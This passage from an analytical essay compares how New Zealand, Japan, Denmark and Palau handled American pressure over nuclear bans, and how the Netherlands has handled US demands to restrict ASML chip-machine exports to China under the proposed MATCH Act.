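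Prebble thinks Lange became an anti-nuclear hero largely by accident, and the misunderstandings of 1984 and 1985 give him plenty of evidence. Shultz thought he had a promise, Palmer did not know about the plan, and Lange was on an atoll when it failed. Hensley believes Washington would have accepted a statement from Lange that simply welcomed the Buchanan as "in conformity with New Zealand policy". That might well have got one ship into harbour. But the two governments then talked for well over a year, with British help and a clear understanding of each other's positions, and still could not agree on a formula, so miscommunication probably did not cause the break, though it explains the timing and much of the bitterness.

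### The thaw

The National Party returned to power in 1990 and kept the Act, as every government of either main party has done since. The Act came closest to repeal in 2004, when the National leader Don Brash reportedly told American officials that the ban would be "gone by lunchtime" if his party won the next election, but the party lost.

By then, the original cause of the dispute had largely disappeared. In 1992 the United States finished removing non-strategic nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and in 1994 it decided that its surface ships would no longer be equipped to carry them. It still refused to say whether particular ships carried nuclear weapons, and it kept its restrictions on New Zealand. Relations improved mainly after New Zealand sent forces to Afghanistan in the early 2000s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New Zealand-United States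 Relations* (2025), the two governments agreed in the Wellington Declaration of 2010 not to let the nuclear difference define their relationship, and the Washington Declaration of 2012 opened the way to closer defence cooperation. Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta visited New Zealand that year and eased the restrictions on New Zealand warships at American bases.

In 2016 Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS Sampson, the first American warship to call in more than thirty years. The Act did not change, and the two countries did not resume their military alliance. Asked about ANZUS that year, Key said "we have no intention of re-joining", according to The Strategist's *Australia and New Zealand* (2016). Officials now assess each vessel before the prime minister decides whether to approve its visit, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's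 guidance for foreign embassies, *Diplomatic Clearances For Aircraft and Vessels* (2026). Palmer offered Washington essentially the same procedure in 1985.

### The price of refusing

Hensley calls the events that led to the break New Zealand's biggest foreign policy mistake. His evidence is that the country spent the next 25 years trying to get back to roughly where it had started. *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, during the first Bush administration, argued that New Zealand's forces had weakened without American intelligence and training. Te Ara records similar complaints within New Zealand, and the charge that the country had become a free rider. Supporters of the ban replied that the country had gained a distinct voice abroad and more freedom to decide whether to join American military operations.

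The military losses fell mostly on officers and intelligence officials. Exporters and ordinary voters, who could have forced the government to back down, lost very little. The American security guarantee also mattered less to New Zealand than to most allies. American officials saw no direct Soviet threat to the country, and Lange did not believe that the United States would stand aside if someone attacked it. He also argued that New Zealand might be safer without an ally whose power rested on nuclear weapons.

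In terms of the refusal condition in the previous section, New Zealand's punishment was almost certain but small. It was small partly because New Zealand is remote, and a country with a hostile neighbour would have lost far more from the same measures. It was also small because the US government chose not to restrict trade. That choice was unrelated to New Zealand's remoteness, and another administration might have decided differently.

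### Submarines and closer alignment

New Zealand has moved closer to the United States in recent years. Chatham House's *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025) describes new military partnerships and government interest in the technology-sharing part of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Defense News' *New Zealand defense minister to help shepherd military-integration push with Australia* (2026) reports that defence spending is due to rise from about 1% of GDP to 2%, and that New Zealand aims to have forces interchangeable with Australia's by 2035. Former prime minister Helen Clark and other senior politicians warned in 2025 that joining AUKUS projects could endanger the country's independence and its trade with China, its largest trading partner.

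Today's arguments about alignment mostly concern China, and the nuclear ban comes up in them because of Australia, New Zealand's only formal ally. Under AUKUS, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which the 1987 Act bars from New Zealand's ports. In May 2026 the defence minister, Chris Penk, suggested that a conversation about how nuclear propulsion differs from nuclear weapons would be helpful. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, rejected the idea within days. RNZ's *Non-negotiable* (2026) quotes him as saying that there would be "no change to our nuclear-free position, period", though Labour doubted that he meant it. Luxon also noted that Australia would not have its first home-built submarine until the mid-2040s. Parliament would have to amend section 11 of the Act before any prime minister could admit one, even if the prime minister was satisfied that it carried no nuclear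 weapons.

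## Nuclear bans that gave way in Japan, Denmark and Palau

Japan and Denmark also had Cold War bans on nuclear weapons but, unlike New Zealand, did not try to find out whether American forces were complying. The United States sent nuclear weapons to Greenland and almost certainly brought them into Japanese ports while both bans remained official policy. Palau, a group of Pacific islands that the United States administered on behalf of the United Nations, put its ban into its constitution. For ten years, support for making an exception fell short of the required 75 per cent majority, and then voters lowered the threshold.

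### Japan's three principles

Japan relied on American forces for its defence, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki no Japanese government could openly welcome American nuclear weapons. The security treaty of 1951 gave Japan no say over how the United States used its bases there. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi renegotiated the treaty in 1960, mainly to gain a say, and the United States agreed to consult Japan before making "major changes" in its forces' equipment. A secret record of the talks defined such a change as the "introduction" of nuclear weapons. In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow their introduction. Parliament later endorsed these three non-nuclear principles by resolution but never made them law.

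The American and Japanese governments understood "introduction" differently. The Americans took it to mean placing or installing nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, so a visit by a destroyer that arrived and left with nuclear rockets did not count. Japanese ministers told parliament that port calls by nuclear-armed ships counted as introduction.

For decades Japanese governments denied that any secret understanding existed. After the opposition won the 2009 election, the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, opened the ministry's files to six scholars. Their report on the so-called secret pacts, *いわゆる「密約」問題に関する有識者委員会報告書* (Kitaoka, Hatano and colleagues, 2010), rejected two explanations for why the negotiators of 1960 had left the meaning of the word open, namely that they overlooked port calls or that each side thought the other agreed with it. Three months before the talks began, the Foreign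 Ministry had drafted a letter that would have required Japan's consent even for ships and aircraft that stayed only briefly, but it apparently never showed the letter to the Americans. In September 1958 an American admiral asked what would happen to ships with nuclear weapons. Douglas MacArthur II, the ambassador to Tokyo, replied that the Japanese government would never bring the matter up, and that if Washington asked, the answer would clearly be no.

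The panel concluded that both sides had deliberately avoided the question because any answer would have wrecked the treaty. Consulting Japan before each nuclear-armed ship called would have revealed which ships carried nuclear weapons, undoing the American policy of neither confirming nor denying their presence. The Seventh Fleet, on which Japan's defence depended, would have had to stay away. But if Japan had openly agreed that port calls needed no consultation, public anger might have ended the renegotiation.

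Leaving the question unresolved let each government keep its own position. The United States held that it did not have to consult Japan about port calls. Japanese ministers argued in parliament that the Americans would have to consult Japan before bringing nuclear weapons into port, that they had not done so, and that their ships therefore carried none. Sato used this argument in January 1968, when the aircraft carrier Enterprise visited Sasebo, and American officials did not contradict him. The panel remarked that the argument shifted responsibility to the United States, since any weapons on board would mean the Americans had broken their word.

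Japanese ministers could claim to be unsure of the American view until April 1963, when Ambassador Edwin Reischauer explained it to the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, over breakfast. Ohira raised no objection, and the government kept telling parliament the same thing as before. The matter seems to have bothered him, since an aide later recalled him muttering the English word "introduction" to himself. In 1974 a retired American admiral testified that ships able to carry nuclear weapons did not unload them before visiting foreign ports. Ohira, by then finance minister, backed a plan to admit publicly that simple port calls were exempt, but the cabinet fell that December and its successor dropped the idea. The next foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, told the American ambassador that protesters would physically block the ports if the policy changed. According to NIDS, the Japanese defence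 ministry's research institute, when interviewers asked Miyazawa about the agreement many years later, he replied that "I don't know" was the only possible answer, although he did know.

Kitaoka and colleagues called the arrangement a "tacit agreement", and so a secret pact in a broad sense, although no signed document set it out. They judged the government's explanations to have been dishonest throughout and in places plainly false, but thought that any verdict should allow for the difficulty of reconciling nuclear deterrence with public feeling. The ministry's records had suspicious gaps, and The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'* reports that Okada could not rule out that nuclear weapons had entered Japan.

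### The bargain over Okinawa

The United States had governed Okinawa since 1945 and had about 1,300 nuclear weapons there in 1967. Sato wanted the islands back without them. In May 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly decided to remove the weapons if the United States got satisfactory terms on other matters and kept the right to store nuclear weapons there in an emergency and to move them through the islands. He withheld his answer until Sato's visit in November. Until then, American officials hinted more and more plainly that the answer would depend on Japanese concessions over textile exports, a clear case of linkage. An American policy paper from the same months, published by the National Security Archive in Washington, notes that Japan "now acquiesces in transit by naval vessels armed with nuclear weapons".

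Japan's Foreign Ministry tried to avoid a secret document by proposing that the public communiqué say Okinawa's return would not prejudice the American position on prior consultation. Meanwhile, Sato's private envoy, the scholar Kei Wakaizumi, was negotiating with Henry Kissinger. On 19 November 1969 Sato and Nixon went into a side room without interpreters. By Wakaizumi's account, they signed a minute there that allowed the United States to ask to bring nuclear weapons back in a great emergency. According to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Document on secret Japan-U.S. nuclear pact kept by ex-PM Sato's family*, Sato promised to grant such a request without delay. Sato's relatives produced the signed copy in 2009. Ryall reports in *Ex-US president Nixon and Japan agreed to deny existence of secret deal* that Nixon considered the agreement "very satisfactory".

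The panel doubted that the minute was a secret pact, reasoning that it promised little more than the communiqué did and that Sato had not passed it on to his successors. The second point is fair, but the first is hard to accept, because the minute went beyond the American right to ask that the communiqué preserved and gave Japan's answer in advance. Sato himself had doubts about the policy he is remembered for, and a month before the summit he told officials that its third principle was a mistake he regretted.

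### A written exception

Port calls mattered much less after the United States took tactical nuclear weapons off its ships in the early 1990s. In March 2010 Okada kept the three principles but told a parliamentary committee how they might be set aside. If Japan's security ever depended on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American vessel, he said, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it, risking its political future, and explain its decision to the public.

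Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is now leaning towards putting that into writing. It would keep the principles but add an emergency exception to three security documents that it plans to revise at the end of the year, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). A senior official argued on 10 November that the exception had to be explicit, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), which cites Kyodo News.

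This time the push to relax the ban appears to come from Japan. Takaichi wrote in a book published in 2024 that refusing entry to nuclear weapons was unrealistic, and her coalition partner wants to consider sharing nuclear weapons with an ally. *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款* (Hung, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper Sankei that securing American involvement will be a major challenge. A Foreign Ministry official told Sankei that the risks outweighed the benefits, given how other countries would react. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*, Takaichi said in Hiroshima in August that her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" the three principles, but she would not say whether it would review them.

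### Denmark's reply about Greenland

Denmark announced in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its soil under present conditions, wording that left room for a change in wartime. The governing Social Democrats campaigned against nuclear weapons, but their country was small, close to the Soviet bloc and dependent on NATO. Washington also badly wanted to use Greenland, a part of the Danish kingdom that lies under the shortest air routes between North America and the Soviet Union. The United States had built a large air base there, at Thule in the far north-west, under a 1951 defence agreement.

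By 1957 American planners expected to need nuclear weapons at Thule. They believed the 1951 agreement already entitled them to store the weapons there, so they debated whether to tell the Danes at all. *No nuclear arms on Danish soil*, a Danish peace group's history on fred.dk, quotes an American document which suggested that Copenhagen "would rather not know officially" and that acting without asking would probably be better than giving the Danes a chance to object.

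The Americans eventually raised the issue, but they did not ask for permission. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Informal Record of Remarks*, Ambassador Val Peterson approached Prime Minister H. C. Hansen on 13 November 1957 to find out whether his government wished to be informed before nuclear weapons arrived in Greenland. Hansen replied in writing five days later that Peterson had presented no concrete plan and had not asked about the Danish government's attitude, and that the ambassador's remarks called for no comment from him.

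If Hansen had said yes, the Americans would have told him about each deployment and he would have had to approve it or object. If he had said no, he would have given up Denmark's say. By declining to comment, he could still claim that Denmark had agreed to nothing, and the Americans, who thought they already had the right, only needed him not to object. The Danish Illusion, a Danish history newsletter, describes the letter as permission and adds that Hansen asked the Americans for secrecy. At a NATO summit in Paris a month later, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thanked Hansen for the "helpful arrangements" in Greenland, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Strategy Project*.

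In February 1958 the United States deployed four nuclear bombs at Thule, along with 15 non-nuclear components, according to *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*. It later kept nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles there until 1965. In the 1960s American bombers carrying nuclear weapons also routinely flew over Greenland, so that some would survive a Soviet surprise attack on their bases.

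### The crash near Thule

On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The crash came two days before a Danish general election and showed Danes that an American aircraft had been carrying nuclear weapons in Greenland. The Danish government insisted that its ban covered Greenland and the airspace above it.

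American officials answered in private. Within a week, they had prepared an account of the exchange with Hansen for the Danes (U.S. Department of State, 1968, cable). Hansen had died in 1960, but his letter left his successors in an awkward position because they could hardly accuse the Americans of deceiving Denmark without risking its disclosure.

The crash nevertheless got Denmark better terms. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the period describes four months of negotiations that ended in a new agreement. In it, the United States promised not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland, or fly them over it, without Danish consent. The United States had already ended its airborne alert flights. By April it had also moved the flights that watched over Thule's missile-warning radar to Alaska, according to the Sri Lanka Guardian (2025). Denmark gained a real promise eleven years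 after announcing its ban, because an accident had made the violation public. It still had no way to check that the United States kept that promise.

Danes learned the rest in the 1990s, when journalists reported on the old bomber flights and former workers at Thule, who feared that contamination from the crash had made them ill, demanded answers. *Denmark's Thulegate* describes the four-page report that the government gave parliament in June 1995. In it, the government confirmed the flights, concluded that the United States had acted in good faith and blamed Hansen for giving a tacit go-ahead. Soon afterwards, the Danish foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, met the American defence secretary, William Perry, in Copenhagen and then assured reporters that nuclear weapons had never been on the ground in Greenland. Within days, Washington informed him by letter that they had been.

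Petersen's mistake shows how little a government can know about a ban that it has chosen not to enforce. He depended on the Americans to tell him what had happened on Danish territory some thirty years earlier. The government then commissioned a full history from a new research institute, which published two volumes in 1997. This did not completely restore trust. After the BBC reported that one of the four bombs might still be missing, another foreign minister ordered a further inquiry in 2009. *The marshal's baton* (Christensen, 2009) concluded that there was no bomb, that there had been none and that nobody had been looking for one.

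### The case for not asking

The best defence of ambiguity is that Japan and Denmark kept both their alliance and a public rule against nuclear weapons, while New Zealand had to choose. The rule also had some practical effect. Kitaoka and colleagues point out that the 1960 treaty allowed Japan to refuse the stationing of nuclear-armed units on its soil, which the Japanese public had feared most. Japan gave way on port calls. Washington also valued the arrangement, and in 1974 Kissinger told the Japanese foreign minister that he appreciated the "statesman-like fashion" in which Japan had handled it.

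It is also awkward for a government to abandon a rule it has repeated for decades. Takaichi has a low opinion of the third principle, yet her government is proposing an exception rather than repeal. If Kishi or Sato had openly allowed port calls, the third principle might not exist today.

However, the public had largely stopped believing in the rule long before the archives opened. In 1981 Reischauer told a Japanese newspaper that American ships brought nuclear weapons into port. In newspaper polls the next month, 77 per cent of Yomiuri respondents and 80 per cent of Asahi respondents thought the government was not keeping nuclear weapons out. Many may have been content with the pretence, but they could not vote on the real policy because ministers would not admit to it. The same was true in Greenland, where people lived and worked near nuclear weapons that their government said were not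 there.

It is also unclear how much damage the truth would have done. When Okada's panel reported, Klingner (2010) of the Heritage Foundation warned in *Politics of Well-Known Japanese "Secrets" Risk American Nuclear Umbrella* that the disclosures could weaken American protection of Japan. The US government expected no serious harm, according to AFP's *Japan's new government lifts lid on US nuclear pacts* (2010), and the alliance continued. But by then American warships had carried no tactical nuclear weapons for almost twenty years. An admission in 1965 might well have led to the blocked harbours Miyazawa predicted.

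### Palau's constitutional lock

Palau had about 15,000 people and depended largely on American money. The United States had governed it since the Second World War, and from 1947 did so as trustee for the United Nations. In 1979 Palauans drafted a constitution for self-government that banned the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of the voters in a referendum agreed. Ninety-two per cent approved the draft. The United States objected that the ban conflicted with its refusal to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. Palauans then voted down a version that met the American objections and adopted the original in July 1980.

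The United States offered Palau independence under a Compact of Free Association. Palau would govern itself and receive about $450 million in aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory*. The United States would take charge of Palau's defence, and could open two bases there and use land in a crisis. American planners saw the islands as a fallback in case they lost their bases in the Philippines.

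By 1986 Palau and the United States had narrowed their nuclear dispute. The compact barred the United States from using, testing, storing or disposing of nuclear weapons in Palau. But it allowed visits by nuclear-powered ships and by ships and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, and Washington did not have to say whether any weapons were on board. Japan had essentially the same arrangement, but Palau would be agreeing to it openly, and its constitution might require 75 per cent of the vote to approve such an agreement.

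| Date | Question | Voted yes | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62% | 75% |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67% | 75% |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72% | 75% |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66% | 75% |
| June 1987 | Compact | 68% | 75% |
| August 1987 | Compact | 73% | 75% |
| February 1990 | Compact | 61% | 75% |
| November 1992 | Lower the threshold for the compact | 62% | Majority of votes, and in three-quarters of the states |
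| November 1993 | Compact | 68% | Simple majority |

A clear majority voted for the compact every time. Voters' views on nuclear weapons are harder to judge, because the compact also offered self-government and money. The 1983 ballot included a separate question on nuclear and other dangerous materials, and only a little over half of voters voted to allow them.

### The courts hold the line

For several years, the constitution's requirement for more than a simple majority worked as intended, even against Palau's own leaders. After the vote of February 1986, Washington and the Palauan government announced that they would accept a simple majority as approval of the compact. American officials reasoned that the higher threshold no longer applied because the United States had promised not to test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in the islands, according to a report in Papers Past. Palau's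 Supreme Court disagreed and refused to treat the compact as ratified, according to Cultural Survival, an organisation that supports indigenous peoples. A document published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, says the American government accepted that it therefore could not bring the compact into force.

Gunmen killed Palau's first president, Haruo Remeliik, in June 1985, although nobody has shown that the compact was the motive. In the summer of 1987 his successor, Lazarus Salii, who had helped negotiate the compact, said the government was running out of money and sent about 900 public employees home without pay. Some camped outside the legislature to demand a settlement. That August, voters backed a constitutional amendment to let a simple majority approve the compact, and 73 per cent then voted for the compact itself.

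A group of women elders went to court to have the amendment struck down. In September they dropped the case after attackers firebombed a house and shot dead the father of a leading opponent of the compact. They filed it again the following year and won. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the government had not followed the constitution's procedure for amendments, so the 75 per cent rule still applied. The compact then received only 61 per cent in February 1990, its lowest share in any of the votes.

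### Why the lock failed

Palau's constitution required 75 per cent of the vote for an exception to the nuclear ban, but it could be amended by a majority of the votes cast that also carried three-quarters of the country's sixteen states. Lowering the threshold was therefore easier than reaching it, and the court rulings could not stop supporters of the compact from doing so if they followed the correct procedure. At the general election of November 1992, 62 per cent of voters approved the change. A year later the compact passed with 68 per cent, less than it had received in either February 1986 or August 1987.

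The amendment rule explains how Palau's ban gave way, but it mattered more that the United States had little to lose by waiting. As trustee it already controlled Palau's defence and could use the islands for military purposes, so after each failed vote it still had most of what it wanted, while Palau had neither independence nor the aid. The constitution could stop a government from signing the compact, but it could not provide another source of income or route out of the trusteeship.

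The delay also became more uncomfortable for Palau over time. The United Nations had put off ending the trusteeship in the hope that Palau and the other American-run territories could leave it together, according to the Habele Institute. In December 1990 the Security Council ended it for the others, which left Palau as the world's last trust territory.

In the refusal condition from the first section, holding firm brought a single punishment, whereas Palau took a loss every year. Suppose a country values its ban at 20 and loses 3 for each year without a settlement. Holding out is worthwhile if it expects the other side to give way within six years, but not if it expects a longer wait. A legal lock can prevent a hasty surrender, but only for as long as the country can bear the delay. The votes also had unequal effects, because a no meant the question would come back, while a yes would settle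 it for decades.

Most Palauans wanted the compact from the start, so the result does not mean that Washington forced it on unwilling people. The 75 per cent rule allowed a quarter of the voters to block what the rest wanted. According to the United Nations, its missions observed the plebiscites of 1990 and 1993. But the voters were choosing between the compact and continued dependence on the United States, the country offering the compact.

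Washington did not give up its secrecy during the wait, even after the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for it. American forces left their Philippine bases in 1992 without moving to Palau. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994. Its constitution still contains the nuclear ban, but American warships may visit without Washington disclosing what they carry.

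## The Netherlands and controls on chip-making machines

The United States wants the Netherlands to tighten a restriction, whereas in the nuclear disputes it wanted its allies to relax one. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, including those that run AI models. Since 2019 American governments have pressed the Dutch to keep more and more of these machines out of China, arguing that the machines could help China's armed forces. The Dutch have agreed to much of this while trying to keep control of the decisions. As of December 2026, Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, under which the United States would impose its own rules on ASML if the Dutch did not adopt equally strict ones.

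### The machines

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns, and only ASML makes them. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, print through a film of water to get finer detail. ASML dominates that market too, and Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* names the Japanese company Nikon as the only other major maker. ASML's customers include TSMC and Samsung, which manufacture chips that other companies design, so most of the AI industry depends on ASML indirectly.

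Chinese manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines, but they can make fairly advanced chips on immersion DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times. The method is slow, and industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, can still use it to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors, so the argument over export controls has moved from EUV machines to older ones.

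### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

ASML's machines contain American technology, including lasers from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, so Washington can control their export in two ways. If American components make up more than a set share of a foreign product, the exporter needs an American licence to send it to certain countries. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with American technology, even if they contain few American parts. The United States used this rule against Huawei in 2020 and later extended it to chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says a company that broke the rule could lose access to American technology, be fined or have its assets seized. Washington has generally tightened its own controls first and given the Netherlands and Japan time to follow.

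The Netherlands also has reasons outside the chip industry to avoid a quarrel with the United States. It relies on the United States for its defence through NATO, and European governments have already spent almost two years disputing tariffs with Washington. Within the industry, American companies buy ASML's machines and order many of the chips that its Asian customers make.

### A licence that lapsed

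In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article opposing the act, adds that the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale on its own. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans shared an intelligence assessment. ASML's export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped.

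The Dutch government let a licence lapse, so it did not have to announce a ban or explain which other machines the same reasoning might cover. But this did not settle how far the restrictions would go. Chinese manufacturers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy, and the US government soon wanted to restrict those as well.

### The rules of 2023

The United States began restricting its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, expecting its allies to follow. Otherwise Dutch and Japanese companies could take over the business that American companies had given up. By early 2023 the three governments had reached an understanding, but they did not publish its terms. After a Dutch newspaper reported a deal in December 2022, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked what the Netherlands would get in return for limiting its exports.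 The government referred them to an earlier letter about the considerations behind its export controls, particularly those on semiconductor technology.

On 8 March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced national controls in a letter to parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She mentioned the military uses of semiconductors and the "geopolitical context" but not China. When an MP asked why, she replied that Dutch export controls do not single out countries, according to *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023). DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) described the decision as an apparent response to American pressure.

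From 1 September exporters needed a Dutch licence for the listed equipment, which included ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000 series upwards. The Dutch government had published the rules two months earlier to give companies time to adapt, according to its announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that the choice of equipment was "surgical", to avoid disrupting the supply of ordinary chips.

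Leaving China out of the text made the rule easier to defend, because European law on goods with both civilian and military uses expects governments to judge each application on its merits. The wording may also have made talks with Beijing easier, although China still protested. Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and promised to keep explaining the measures to Chinese officials.

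### Taking back two older machines

The Dutch list left out two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States itself began restricting their export, on the grounds that they contained American parts. ASML struggled to get licences from both governments, and Dutch MPs asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty.

In September 2024 a new trade minister, Reinette Klever, extended the Dutch licence requirement to both machines, saying she did so "for our security". ASML then told its shareholders that it would apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the relevant parts of the Dutch rules used the American wording.

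The Dutch thus regained the right to decide on export licences for the machines by agreeing to restrict what the United States already restricted. A national licence still has some value, because Dutch officials may approve an application that American officials would have refused, and a Dutch minister answers to parliament for the decision. The Dutch government extended its licensing rules again from April 2025.

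### Servicing and the MATCH Act

The next dispute was over machines already in China. Lithography machines need constant maintenance, and ASML keeps staff at its customers' factories to calibrate them and replace parts. The United States forbids its toolmakers from doing this work at advanced Chinese factories, while the Netherlands and Japan still allow it. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to become inoperable within a year without service. But it points out that most of the engineers doing the work are Chinese and could stay on at higher pay if ASML left. Chinese suppliers could also replace some of the parts, though they would find this hardest for lithography machines.

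Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would cover all immersion DUV machines and direct the American government to seek controls under which allies would normally refuse every application to export to China. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to match American controls, which can be extended once by up to 90 days, and the House version gives them 240 days. If allies miss the deadline, Washington would use the foreign direct product rule to impose the restrictions itself. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill is meant to close the gaps that let China obtain advanced tools from non-American suppliers and put American producers at a disadvantage. The bill would therefore benefit those producers as well as serve American security.

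The Dutch government accepts that uncontrolled exports are dangerous but objects to another country deciding by law what a Dutch company may sell. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, took this position in written answers to parliament in May, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). In June he went to Washington to lobby officials and members of Congress. He told Bloomberg that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Digital Pakistan reported that during the same visit the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to make chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China. The Dutch presumably hoped to show Congress that they were already reliable partners.

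For months European governments expected President Trump, who treats chip restrictions as something to bargain with, to keep the bill from passing. But in November a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China hardened opinion in Congress. When European officials raised their concerns, the White House told them that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it, according to the Greek news site ot.gr, citing Politico. Here the dominant partner is the one using Putnam's two-table argument, since its executive can say its legislature leaves it no choice. If the bill becomes law, later presidents will also have less freedom to relax the controls in a deal with the Dutch or the Chinese.

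Congress has made a concession. Earlier drafts would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new terms would allow it with American permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Dutch rejected this compromise, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which cites Bloomberg. ASML might keep some of its service business under the new terms, but it would again have to apply to Washington, a requirement the Dutch ended for the two older machines in 2024.

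By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Dutch cabinet is trying to have the two separated and wrote to Congress on 4 December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

| Export to China | Position in early December 2026 | Under the MATCH Act |
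|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Dutch have never allowed a sale | No sales |
| Advanced immersion DUV machines | Dutch licence needed since September 2023 | Refusal as the normal answer |
| The 1970i and 1980i | Dutch licence needed since September 2024, after eleven months of American control | Refusal as the normal answer |
| Servicing of installed machines | The Dutch allow it | American permission needed for restricted machines |

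### What the Dutch gained and gave up

The Dutch gave up the Chinese market for EUV machines and the freedom to sell most immersion machines without a licence. In return they kept national licensing, a narrower list than Washington wanted, rules that named no country, and several years in which ASML could go on selling DUV machines to China. They may also have weakened their argument against American extraterritorial law. ChinaTalk notes that they have implicitly accepted Washington's use of the foreign direct product rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries.

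The extra time was worth a lot to ASML. China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022, before the Dutch restricted DUV machines, to 40 per cent in 2024, after they had done so. Chinese manufacturers were evidently buying what they could while it was still allowed. China's share of ASML's total revenue was 33 per cent in 2025 and 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

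This drop makes the loss look larger than it is. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so it earned about €10.8 billion from China. For 2026 it expects about €9 billion from China out of €44 to 45 billion, according to aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*. It therefore expects its Chinese revenue to fall by about a sixth while its sales elsewhere grow fast.

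Washington sees those same sales as evidence that the narrow Dutch approach was inadequate. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore work slowly, which helps explain why the bill's supporters care so much about servicing.

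Opponents of the bill also dispute that it would make anyone safer. Hindustan Times argues that a wide ban would reduce the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics, and would speed up China's efforts to build its own chipmaking tools. Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market for these tools has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. But some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because Beijing has had good reason to want its own machines since at least 2019.

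### Whether a chokepoint gives a small state leverage

Chatham House says that ASML's position gives the Netherlands a geopolitical bargaining chip. Jetten has called lithography one of the few technologies for which both America and China depend on Europe, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Dutch critics complain that the government has let Washington push it around anyway. Jetten would not say whether he would use ASML's position to pressure the United States when reporters asked him on 4 December, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. He added that the country had to be prepared for everything.

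The most drastic threat the Netherlands could make would be to stop ASML from supplying American chipmakers. The damage would be severe because they could not buy EUV machines anywhere else. But the United States could respond by cutting ASML off from American components, and ASML might then be unable to finish machines for anyone. It could also raise tariffs or cast doubt on its military protection of the Netherlands. In the long run, an interruption would give ASML's customers a reason to fund a rival.

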